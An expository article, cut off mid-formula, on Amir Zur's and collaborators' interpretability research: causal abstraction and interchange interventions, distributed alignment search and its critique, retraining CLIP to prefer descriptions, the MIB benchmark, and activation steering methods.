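# Amir Zur's research on causal abstraction, steering and subliminal learning in language models

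## Who is Amir Zur, and what is causal abstraction?

Amir Zur is a researcher in natural language processing who studies neural networks, mostly language models, by changing their internal activity while they run and measuring the effect on the output. He took a BA in linguistics and an MS in computer science at Stanford University, where his research was advised by Christopher Potts and Atticus Geiger, according to his homepage. *Group*, the web page of Potts's Stanford research group, lists Zur's 2023 honors thesis, *Causal Abstraction for Interpretable, Debiased, and Accessible Language Models*. Zur's publication list also has two papers from that year, one on explaining models through concepts (fourth of five authors) and one on labelling exam questions with learning objectives (first author). At the Pr(Ai)²R Group he worked on how language models make decisions while generating text,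 and in August 2024 he joined Microsoft as a data scientist. By early 2026 he was affiliated with Stanford again. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week red-teaming study of autonomous language-model agents, lists him there as fifteenth of 38 authors.

His research uses several technical terms. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Activations are the internal numbers a network computes while it processes an input. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers in which attention heads move information from one token position to another. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new data. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing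 resources because it trains small added low-rank matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to represent activations using a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise.

Researchers can inspect all of a model's weights and activations. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, these numbers account for everything the model does but don't help a reader understand the principles behind it. Zur is the third of the paper's eleven authors; Geiger and the philosopher Thomas Icard, listed first and last, are the corresponding authors. The paper uses a mathematical relation between two causal models to distinguish short, readable algorithms that faithfully describe a network from those that are merely plausible.

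### Two models and a map between them

A causal model, in the deterministic form that Geiger and colleagues use, has a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and one mechanism per variable that computes its value from the others. A neural network fits this description, with its activations as the variables, and so does a three-line algorithm. Running the model means finding values for all the variables that satisfy every mechanism at once.

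The simplest intervention, a hard intervention, replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. The variable then stays at that value whatever its causes do, and everything downstream changes accordingly. A soft intervention replaces the mechanism with a different function. Geiger and colleagues add a more general operation, the interventional, which takes the old mechanism and returns a new one. For example, an interventional can flip whatever value the variable would have had.

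The extra generality is necessary because networks tend to spread a concept over many neurons, each of which also carries parts of other concepts. Overwriting those neurons completely would destroy the other concepts too, so an intervention on one concept has to preserve part of the neurons' original values.

Any function from models to models counts as an interventional, so interventionals in general need not behave like hard interventions. The paper therefore singles out families of them that share two properties of hard interventions. Interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable overrides the first. Such a family forms an intervention algebra. One of the paper's examples is fixing a single digit of an integer. The digits aren't listed as variables, but fixing the tens digit leaves the hundreds digit unchanged,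 and fixing the tens digit twice keeps only the second choice, so each digit can serve as a variable. A concept spread across neurons can also serve as a variable in this way.

Now take a low-level model $\mathcal{L}$ (the network) and a high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ (the algorithm). Two maps connect them. The map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network when, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

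$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm with it.

In constructive abstraction, the case that matters most in practice, each high-level variable gets its own group of low-level variables. The groups do not overlap, and the analyst ignores any low-level variables left over. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment of this kind breaks down into three steps: dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values whose differences don't matter at the higher level.

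Trained networks will seldom satisfy the equation perfectly, so the paper also defines approximate abstraction. The analyst chooses a measure of similarity between states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average, which together give a single score for how well the algorithm fits. Geiger and colleagues don't set a minimum acceptable score. They say it depends on the application, because some inputs may need a perfectly faithful account for safety reasons, while for others it matters less.

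### Testing a hypothesis about addition

Suppose a network adds three numbers, X, Y and Z, and the hypothesis is that it first computes an intermediate sum S = X + Y and then adds Z. The base input is (1, 2, 3), which sums to 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), which sums to 15. On the source input, S is 4 + 5 = 9. If the algorithm runs on the base input with S set to 9, it returns 9 + 3 = 12.

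The experiment on the network repeats this step. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the activations that supposedly hold S, then runs it on the base and replaces those activations with the recorded ones. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. Neither input has 12 as its correct answer, so a network that outputs 12 is doing something that its ordinary behaviour would never reveal. An output of 6 means the patched activations made no difference, 15 means they carry the whole answer, and 9 is what the network would output if they held only X.

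A single pair of inputs is weak evidence, however. If the network really adds Y and Z first and the patched activations hold that sum, the source supplies 11, the base supplies X = 1, and the output is again 12. All the two-number partial sums lead to the same prediction here because every number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base. With (10, 20, 30) as the source, the predictions differ, since S = X + Y gives 33 and S = Y + Z gives 51.

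Hence the standard score averages over many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim \mathbb{P}}\big[\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{out}(\tau(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{out}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})]\big].$$

If 870 of 1,000 patches on the adding network give the predicted sum, IIA is 87%. The choice of pairs matters because when base and source are the same input, the patch changes nothing and IIA only measures how often the network and the algorithm give the same output. The number of possible answers also matters, since an IIA of 50% would be well above chance for sums but no better than chance for a balanced yes-or-no task.

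Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a yes-or-no task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair, then compares the two results. They build a small network by hand to implement this algorithm and check every case in code. With three shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base input with one source input, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them. Because they chose the weights to implement the algorithm, this shows that a network can meet the definition but leaves open whether training produces such networks.

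Trained networks have an extra complication: they need not keep S in neurons of its own. Imagine that the adding network has two neurons,

$$h_1 = 0.8S - 0.6Z, \qquad h_2 = 0.6S + 0.8Z,$$

and outputs $0.2h_1 + 1.4h_2$, which works out to S + Z. Its sums are always correct. Yet patching $h_1$ from the source gives 6.6, patching $h_2$ gives 14.4, and patching both gives 15. No choice of neurons yields 12, although S is plainly there. It lies along a tilted direction, $0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2$. If one rotates the coordinates so that this direction becomes an axis, replaces the value on that axis with the source's 9, and rotates back, the neurons take the values 5.4 and 7.8 and the output is 12.

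Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others introduced in a 2023 paper without Zur, finds such directions automatically. It starts from an arbitrary rotation of the activations (formally, an orthogonal matrix), performs the swap in the rotated coordinates, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, but not the network itself, to reduce the difference over many base and source pairs. In a network that had learned hierarchical equality from data, and whose method isn't apparent from its weights, DAS found a rotation under which the tree-shaped algorithm fits.

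### Other methods in the same terms

Much of *Causal Abstraction* restates existing interpretability methods as cases of a single relation, causal abstraction. Activation patching is the same as an interchange intervention. Path patching, which targets the connection between two components, is an interchange intervention whose replacement values come from another interchange intervention.

Circuit analysis looks for a small set of connections that suffices for some behaviour. In the paper's terms, its high-level model has three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that is on when every connection outside the circuit has been cut. Claiming that a set of connections is the circuit means claiming that the output still shows the behaviour when the switch is on.

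In this framework, an SAE is a change of coordinates, like the rotation in DAS but learned without any hypothesis about an algorithm. Because an SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly, it gives only an approximate translation of the network, and someone still has to work out which features match which high-level variables. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations to push the output in some direction. It also fits the framework if $\omega$ covers such additions in place of interchange interventions, though the paper notes that successful steering may give control of a model without showing how it reasons.

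Describing the methods in terms of causal abstraction shows what each one can establish. It doesn't prove that any of them works, and the paper reports no new experiment on a language model. In ablation, for example, a researcher deletes some activations to find out whether the model needs a concept. The matching high-level model has a variable for whether the concept was deleted, but none for the values the concept can take. An ablation study can therefore show that a network uses the concept of grammatical number, but not what it does with singular and plural. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a complicated model's behaviour near a given input, is weaker still. It matches only inputs and outputs, so two networks that behave identically get the same explanation even if they work very differently inside.

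### If the map can be anything

The relation between a network and an algorithm depends on the map that connects them, and Geiger and colleagues deliberately put few limits on that map. DAS uses rotations, which can find a concept only if the network encodes it linearly, as a direction or flat subspace of the activations. Geiger and colleagues thought the theory should not assume linear encoding. They suggest that analysts may need invertible non-linear networks where rotations fail, and that experiments should determine whether a given way of dividing up the activations is useful.

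In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that this freedom makes the definition trivial. As interpretability researchers use the term in practice, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided five assumptions hold. First, the set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Second, different inputs must produce different activations at every layer. Third, every output must be reachable from some state of every layer. Fourth, the network must have room to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order. Fifth, the network must solve the task.

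The addition example shows why. If every input leaves its own distinct trace in the activations, a complicated enough map can recover the base and source inputs from a patched state. If every output is reachable, some state of the layer makes the network print 12. The map then only has to match each patched state to one that produces the required output, like a lookup table. The hypothesis passes every test, and so would a rival hypothesis about the same network. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but doesn't establish whether anyone could learn it from limited data.

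So they tried to learn such a map, starting with a small three-layer network trained on hierarchical equality with vectors in place of shapes. The network was more than 99% accurate. They compared three maps of increasing strength: single neurons left as they are, the rotations of DAS, and reversible non-linear networks. With rotations, the fit of the tree-shaped algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer. The original DAS work had found the same pattern, and a researcher could use such a result to infer where a network does its comparing. With the non-linear map, the drop disappeared and IIA was close to perfect at every layer. They then applied the non-linear map to an untrained network with random weights. In the best of five runs, IIA exceeded 80% on a task with two possible answers.

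Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on indirect object identification. In this task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The candidate algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. They used openly available Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learn the task. Yet with a non-linear map at the middle layer, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of every size, with an IIA of 100%. The 410-million-parameter model begins to get the task right around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect scores at every stage of training, including the first.

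A random network has no method for finding recipients, so the score must reflect what the map computes rather than what the network does. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumed a network that solves its task. The one failure was a third algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first object into a variable before computing the answer. Its score stayed near 50% under all the maps. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm, since the network seems to retain the information.

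The theorem does not apply to rotations, which are the maps DAS uses in practice. In the Pythia experiment, the linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would hope if the method reads a network's computation without supplying it. But the linear map sometimes scored above the network's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn a little of the task. A rotation will also miss any variable that a network encodes non-linearly, and recent work suggests some networks do this. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade the complexity of a map against its accuracy. Similar arguments about probes, which are small models trained to read a concept off the activations, ended without agreement.

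Sutter and colleagues thank both Geiger and Potts, whose work they criticize, for feedback. The closest thing to a reply came a month later in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a philosophy paper by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025). They treat the problem of which mappings to allow as an old one. Early accounts of what it takes for a physical system to run a program required only some mapping from the system's states to the program's states, and a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this requirement was too easy to satisfy.

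Geiger, Harding and Icard show that the problem arises even with seven binary variables. In their example, one circuit compares inputs one and two, compares inputs three and four, and then compares the results. A second circuit has one variable for the first comparison and another that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, which the output copies. A one-to-one recoding of the variables turns the second circuit into the first, including a variable for the comparison of inputs three and four, which the second circuit never computed as a separate step. The mathematics of translation alone doesn't rule out this recoding. They argue that the constraints should come from generalization and prediction, so that a mapping is judged by what it lets one predict.

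Sutter and colleagues' data give that answer some support. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, IIA collapsed, as expected if the map had memorised particular names. But their other maps had passed tests on unseen sentences, so an ordinary held-out test set is too weak a check on a flexible map. A persuasive IIA result needs test inputs that differ in kind from the training inputs, and a random network of the same shape as a control. Neither paper settles how different the inputs must be.

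## Can interventions improve a model and rank interpretability methods?

DAS trains a rotation but doesn't change the network. Training the network too, with the same swap of activations, can put a concept in a chosen place rather than find it there. Zur, Kreiss and colleagues tried this on CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that matches images with text, in *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024). Zur is the first of five authors, and the paper appeared at EMNLP, a large natural language processing conference.

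### Teaching CLIP what a text is for

CLIP converts an image and a text into vectors. Its training made the two vectors similar when the image and text belonged together and dissimilar otherwise. Other researchers turned that similarity into CLIPScore, a measure of how well a text fits an image. CLIPScore doesn't need a human-written reference text, so it is easy to apply to new images.

However, CLIPScore doesn't account for the text's purpose. A caption adds to an image that the reader can see, while a description has to replace it. One photograph in the data is described as Jimi Hendrix playing a Fender Stratocaster, in black and white, and captioned with his name, the venue and the date. Many people who are blind or have low vision use screen readers, which read web pages aloud, including any "alt text" attached to images. With only the caption, they would learn where and when Hendrix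 played but not what the picture shows. Both texts match the photograph, so both can get a high CLIPScore. In 2022 Kreiss and others had found that CLIPScore didn't correlate with ratings of alt text by either sighted people or blind and low-vision people.

The training data came from Concadia, a set of 96,918 images that each have a description, a caption and some surrounding text. The original CLIP scored the description higher than the caption for 49.4% of the images, which is no better than chance. Zur and colleagues wanted to raise this figure without damaging CLIP's ability to pick the right text for an image.

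They compared two training objectives. The behavioural objective runs CLIP on the image with each text and rewards a higher score $s$ for the description:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(\mathrm{desc})}}{e^{s(\mathrm{desc})} + e^{s(\mathrm{cap})}}.$$

The other objective, IIT-DAS, combines DAS with interchange intervention training, which trains a network to respond to swapped activations as a causal model predicts. The causal model here has three variables: the image and text, the text's purpose (to describe or to caption), and the similarity score. CLIP scores the image with its caption, then rescores the same pair with one subspace of its activations set to its values for the description. Training pushes the second score above the first. It also pushes a description's score down when the subspace holds values from a caption.

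The two runs in this objective differ only in the subspace, so CLIP can satisfy the objective only by making its score depend on what the subspace holds. The objective never compares an ordinary description with an ordinary caption. In the best configuration, the subspace had 256 dimensions in the tenth of twelve layers. That was half of the model's 512 dimensions and the largest size Zur and colleagues tried, so the concept's location is known but not very narrow.

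They trained with each objective in two ways, by updating all of CLIP's weights and by using LoRA. To measure how much of its original ability CLIP had kept, they tested it on three image classification tasks: Food101 (dishes), ImageNet (general objects) and CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 categories). The figures are averages over five runs. The last column is the correlation between CLIPScore and the overall ratings that blind and low-vision people gave to alt text.

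| Training | Prefers description | Food101 (F1) | ImageNet (F1) | CIFAR-100 (F1) | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 76.4% | 53.6% | 61.5% | 0.08 |
| Behavioural, all weights | 90.1% | 27.8% | 14.6% | 30.9% | 0.29 |
| Behavioural, LoRA | 90.3% | 64.4% | 42.2% | 55.6% | 0.36 |
| IIT-DAS, all weights | 88.9% | 35.1% | 19.5% | 42.8% | 0.24 |
| IIT-DAS, LoRA | 86.6% | 73.6% | 45.1% | 53.7% | 0.19 |

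Using LoRA made more difference than the choice of objective. Updating all the weights taught CLIP the preference but ruined much of its ability to classify images, whereas LoRA kept most of that ability. With LoRA, IIT-DAS scored about four points lower on the preference than the other objective did, but higher on Food101 and ImageNet and slightly lower on CIFAR-100. The 95% confidence intervals of the two LoRA versions overlap on all three tasks, so the evidence that IIT-DAS better preserves old abilities is suggestive at best. Zur and colleagues also chose which checkpoint of each run to report using a score that gave 10% weight to these three tasks, which may slightly inflate the transfer results.

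The ratings came from an earlier experiment by Kreiss and others, in which 16 blind and low-vision participants judged 68 descriptions of 18 images. All four retrained versions agreed with the participants better than the original CLIP did. Zur and colleagues see a trend in which models that separate descriptions from captions more sharply also agree better with the participants, but the evidence for it is thin. In a second set of correlations in the paper, behavioural training with LoRA scores 0.29 instead of 0.36, level with IIT-DAS on all weights. The error bounds cover only the variation between training runs. If each description counts once, a correlation of 0.3 over 68 descriptions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.50. Retraining also did not significantly improve agreement about irrelevant details, which Zur and colleagues attribute to leaving out the article around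 each image.

IIT-DAS has a clearer advantage in explaining why a text got its score. Integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, estimates how much each word contributed to the output. Zur and colleagues restricted the calculation to the part of the effect that passes through the trained subspace. Hendrix's name raised the overall score because it matched the picture, but its contribution through the subspace was negative, as one would expect if names are more typical of captions. Across 420 distinct tokens, contributions through the subspace correlated at 0.23 with human ratings of how easily a word evokes a mental image, compared with 0.03 for contributions that bypassed it. Behavioural training produced no such gap (0.24 and 0.30).

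An earlier paper of Zur's was a forerunner of this method. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to copy a classifier's output on restaurant reviews and to predict how that output would change if, say, the service had been bad. One version used interchange intervention training to store each concept in separate hidden states. The copies classified reviews about as well as the original, so they could replace it.

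Zur and colleagues present the CLIP result as a proof of concept, with one model and one dataset. The CLIP version they used has about 150 million parameters, and image-text scoring has since moved towards larger models that can also generate text. *VladVA* (2025), for example, converts such a model into one that scores image-text pairs, again with LoRA, and reports better results than CLIP-like models of similar size. Those gains are in retrieval and in handling how words combine, which differ from judging whether a text could replace a picture.

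### How MIB scores a circuit

In the retrained CLIP, the concept's location is known because training put it there. In an ordinary language model, different interpretability methods can place the same computation in different locations, and their inventors have often tested them on different tasks. Aaron Mueller, Geiger and many co-authors, including Zur, released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare such methods on the same data. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the variables of a causal model.

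*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up. The four models are GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Both tracks use indirect object identification, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC test. The variable track adds RAVEL, a set of prompts about the country, continent and language of cities. MIB includes a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. Part of the test data is private, so entrants have to upload their results for scoring.

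A circuit in MIB is a set of connections, or edges, between attention heads and MLPs, the blocks that process each token position separately. To test one, the benchmark replaces everything outside it with activations from a counterfactual input that has a different answer. It then measures $m$, the gap between the logits of the original answer and the counterfactual one. Faithfulness compares the circuit $C$ with the full network $N$ and an empty circuit:

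$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the right answer's logit is 4 higher than the counterfactual answer's in the full model, and 4 lower when everything is replaced. A circuit in which it is 2 higher has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. A circuit in which it is 6 higher scores 1.25, because the circuit leaves out components that reduced this difference in the full model.

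Methods submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges. MIB combines their scores in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit containing a proportion $k$ of the edges. A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means that the method finds components that help with the task. A low CMD (circuit-model distance) means that its circuits behave like the full model. An overshoot therefore improves CPR and worsens CMD.

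The leading methods in the original benchmark were attribution methods, which estimate each edge's importance, and mask optimization, which learns which edges to keep. Edge attribution patching (EAP), an attribution method, uses gradients to approximate the effect of patching each edge, which is much faster than patching them one at a time. A variant called EAP-IG averages gradients over several points between the two inputs. On indirect object identification with Qwen, Arad and colleagues list a CPR of 0.26 for plain EAP and 1.63 for EAP-IG applied to the inputs. This version of EAP-IG has the best or joint best CPR among their listed baselines in seven of eleven model-task combinations. Actually patching each edge scored higher than it on GPT-2 (2.30 against 1.85) but lower on both Qwen tasks.

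### DAS, neurons and sparse autoencoders

In the variable track, a method supplies a "featurizer", which rewrites an activation vector as a set of features, and names the features that hold a given variable. The score is interchange intervention accuracy. One variable in the multiple-choice task is the position of the right answer. If the right answer comes fourth in the base question and second in the source, putting the source's value into the base run should make the model choose the letter of the base question's second option.

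The table gives some of the scores that Arad and colleagues list, averaged over layers. "Neurons" means swapping only the dimensions of the vector that a learned mask selects, and "SAE" means that the mask selects SAE features instead. "Full vector" means swapping the whole vector at that point.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a city, Llama | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
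| Carried 1 in addition, Llama | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Carried 1 in addition, Gemma | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |
| Position of right answer, Llama | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Answer letter, Gemma | 95 | 84 | 73 | 61 |

DAS scores highest among the baselines in 13 of the 14 combinations of variable and model, all except carrying in Gemma. SAE features score lower than plain neurons in all 12 combinations where both have a score. Those scores are averages over layers, and if we compare each method's best layer instead, SAEs score higher in three of the 12, by one point each. AxBench, a steering benchmark, also found that SAEs performed worse than simpler methods.

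This is a setback for SAEs as a way of finding variables that people have specified in advance. But the comparison favours DAS, which trains directly on interchange interventions like those in the test. An SAE learns its features without information about the target variable, and only the mask uses that information. An SAE might still find a concept that nobody thought to specify, but this track can't measure that.

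The averages also need careful reading. For Gemma's answer letter, the full vector scores 61 on average but 100 at its best layer, where DAS cannot improve on it. DAS's lead comes from layers where swapping part of the vector works better than swapping all of it. This may be for a good reason, since a full swap may also overwrite information that the model needs from the base input, as it did in the adding network. But *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) argues that training objectives inflate the effects of learned subspaces. If so, some of the lead would come from the training rather than from a variable that the model itself uses.

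### Has MIB become a standard?

The first public test of the benchmark was a shared task at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop. Arad and colleagues received ten methods from four teams, three of them in the circuit track. In that track, a team led by Philipp Mondorf averaged the scores of several existing methods and raised the best CPR on indirect object identification from 2.30 to 2.43 for GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 for Qwen. The team submitted nothing for Gemma or Llama.

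Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, studied how to choose edges once they have been scored. They resampled the training data, discarded edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign, and searched for the best overall selection. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but it did worse than plain EAP on multiple-choice questions with Llama (0.45 against 0.09). Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner", since the best method depends on the metric. Arad and Belinkov were among the task's organizers and also on this team, so the group of early users was small.

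The only team in the variable track added non-linear functions to DAS. On RAVEL with Llama, this raised the score for continents from 75 to 84 and for countries from 58 to 70. On addition, it scored 53, against 54 for DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that the new featurizers may be learning the variable themselves, and they cite the proof by Sutter and colleagues that a flexible enough map can fit any algorithm. MIB's private test set for indirect object identification contains names and objects absent from the public data, which helps against memorisation, but Arad and colleagues still ask for more controls.

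Researchers continued to use the benchmark in 2026, mostly to compare new methods with the published baselines. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, a replacement for integrated gradients, on MIB's circuit track with Llama. It averaged three runs and took the scores of existing methods from the original MIB paper. In November, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) used MIB's variable tasks to compare another method with DAS, giving both the same number of dimensions and including a random subspace as a floor. Most of its scores come from a single run, following MIB's practice. Only the multiple-choice experiment was repeated three times. The spread there was 0.9 points either way, and a single test pair changed the score by 0.8 points, so differences of a point or two on that task mean little.

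CPR has drawn the sharpest criticism. On indirect object identification with Gemma, EAP-IG on the inputs has a CPR of 3.20, so on average its circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than Gemma does. The same method has an almost perfect CMD of 0.04, but the two numbers describe different circuits because, as Nikankin and colleagues explain, MIB selects different edges for each metric. It ranks edges by score for CPR, which puts harmful edges last, and by the absolute size of the score for CMD. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) separates the area under the faithfulness curve up to 1 from the area above 1, which is overshoot, and attributes most of the CPR lead of a recent method, Matryoshka Attribution, to overshoot. The paper introduces a competing method, but its calculation is easy to follow. CMD is the better metric if the aim is to explain what a model does.

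*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that averages over a dataset can also hide failures on single inputs. A circuit that overshoots on half the prompts and fails on the rest could still have an average faithfulness near 1. *Query Circuits* (2025) addresses this by looking for a circuit behind the answer to a single prompt, and scores it with a capped version of the gap that CMD measures. MIB also mostly tests models on tasks they do well, which leaves their mistakes largely unexamined. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses MIB's data to examine whether circuits account for wrong answers too. Llama gets 122 of the 586 public test questions wrong in the harder ARC set, but only 56 of 1,000 subtractions.

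MIB's choice of models and tasks also limits how far its results generalize. Its largest model has 8 billion parameters and dates from 2024. Indirect object identification is among the most studied tasks in the field, so developers already know much of what a method should find there. None of the tasks involves the long chains of reasoning or tool use for which people now use language models. A high rank on MIB is evidence that a method works on short prompts with short answers, but anyone using the method would have to check separately that it works on anything longer.

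MIB also evaluates only localization, so a method can score perfectly in the circuit track without anyone knowing what the heads in the circuit do. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), explaining what a circuit's components do has rarely been benchmarked and still depends largely on human analysts. The paper offers a first benchmark for AI agents that try to explain circuits, built on InterpBench, a collection of small models whose circuits are known in advance.

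## Where and when can a language model be steered?

Steering has a more practical aim than the localization that MIB tests: to change what a model writes, often over many sentences, without retraining it. The simplest recipe for a steering vector, the vector added to the activations, is difference-in-means. Take $n$ texts that show the behaviour, $m$ texts that don't, and subtract the average activation on the second set from the average on the first:

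$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h(x_j^{-}), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

Averaging removes much of what varies from text to text, such as the topic, and leaves the direction in which the two sets differ. The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. If it is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Geiger and colleagues point out that the addition, unlike a swap between two inputs, can produce activations that no input would cause.

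The formula doesn't specify where in the network to add the vector or at which point in the text. Zur has worked on both questions, using tools and test methods that draw heavily on his collaborators' work.

### The setting: pyvene and AxBench

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) describe *pyvene*, a free software library for interventions. Zur is not among the paper's eight authors. Researchers had usually written intervention code for a single project. With pyvene, they specify the layer, component and type of change in a short configuration, which others can download with the model. The same format covers swapping activations between inputs, adding a vector, and training a DAS rotation.

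In one demonstration, they gave Pythia-6.9B sentences such as "Sarah walked because she" and looked for the name's gender in the model's activations. A linear probe detected it with 100% accuracy at almost every layer and position. DAS, limited to a single direction, found far fewer places where swapping the activations changed the pronoun. A probe can therefore detect information at a location where it has no effect on the output, so probe accuracy alone doesn't show where to steer.

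AxBench (2025) compares steering methods on Gemma-2 models. Its authors include Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and Potts, but again not Zur. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, and the method tries to make the response include a concept, such as baseball. GPT-4o gives each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is their harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a fluent response that follows the instruction but never mentions baseball scores 0.

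The table shows results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 at two layers. The last two rows come from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), a reply to AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (learned edit to activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (learned edit along one direction) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
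| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, reply, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, reply, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Telling the model what to include worked better than every intervention on its activations. Fine-tuning was second best. SAE features did worse than difference-in-means, which needs no second network.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov blame the choice of features. Researchers usually pick an SAE feature by looking at the texts that activate it, but a feature that detects a word in the input may not make the model write about it. For example, one feature responds strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it had no useful effect, and eventually the model began to repeat "school". Amplifying a feature for hair in a later layer produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. To tell such features apart in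 advance, they multiply a feature's vector by the unembedding, the output matrix that turns a final activation into logits, and note which tokens score highest. Then they amplify the feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether those tokens become more probable. The filtered scores in the table use only features that pass this test.

The filter accounts for only part of the gain. At layer 31 their unfiltered features scored 0.387, against 0.140 in AxBench, so most of the improvement there must come from other differences in how they steered. The filtered average also leaves out the features that failed, which probably makes the remaining set easier.

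Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead matched SAE features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. With tags from several of the sites, SAE steering equaled AxBench's LoRA score. Prompting stayed ahead. It also improved with the new labels, which suggests that the tags are simpler concepts than AxBench's. The filter from the earlier reply helped only a little in their tests. AxBench's low SAE scores thus reflect its labels and settings as much as SAEs, but prompting still leads in both replies. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it useful mainly for research.

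### Choosing attention heads by their effect on whole responses

AxBench fixes the layer in advance. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues instead select individual attention heads in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026). Zur is the second of four authors. They presented an early version, *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, at a workshop in July 2025.

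Some behaviours, such as writing in verse, have no single token that identifies them, whereas a few stock words can identify a refusal. Testing every attention head by generating text and having someone judge it would be slow and expensive. Generative Causal Mediation (GCM) avoids this by having the model score two responses it has already written.

Take the question "What is truth?" with the instruction to respond in prose or in verse. The model first answers both versions, which gives a prose response and a verse response. It then runs on the prose prompt, with the output of one attention head replaced by that head's output on the verse prompt. The indirect effect of head $Z$ compares how probable the two stored responses are in this patched state:

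$$\mathrm{IE}(Z) = \log \pi(r_{\mathrm{verse}} \mid p_{\mathrm{prose}}, z \leftarrow z_{\mathrm{verse}}) - \log \pi(r_{\mathrm{prose}} \mid p_{\mathrm{prose}}, z \leftarrow z_{\mathrm{verse}}).$$

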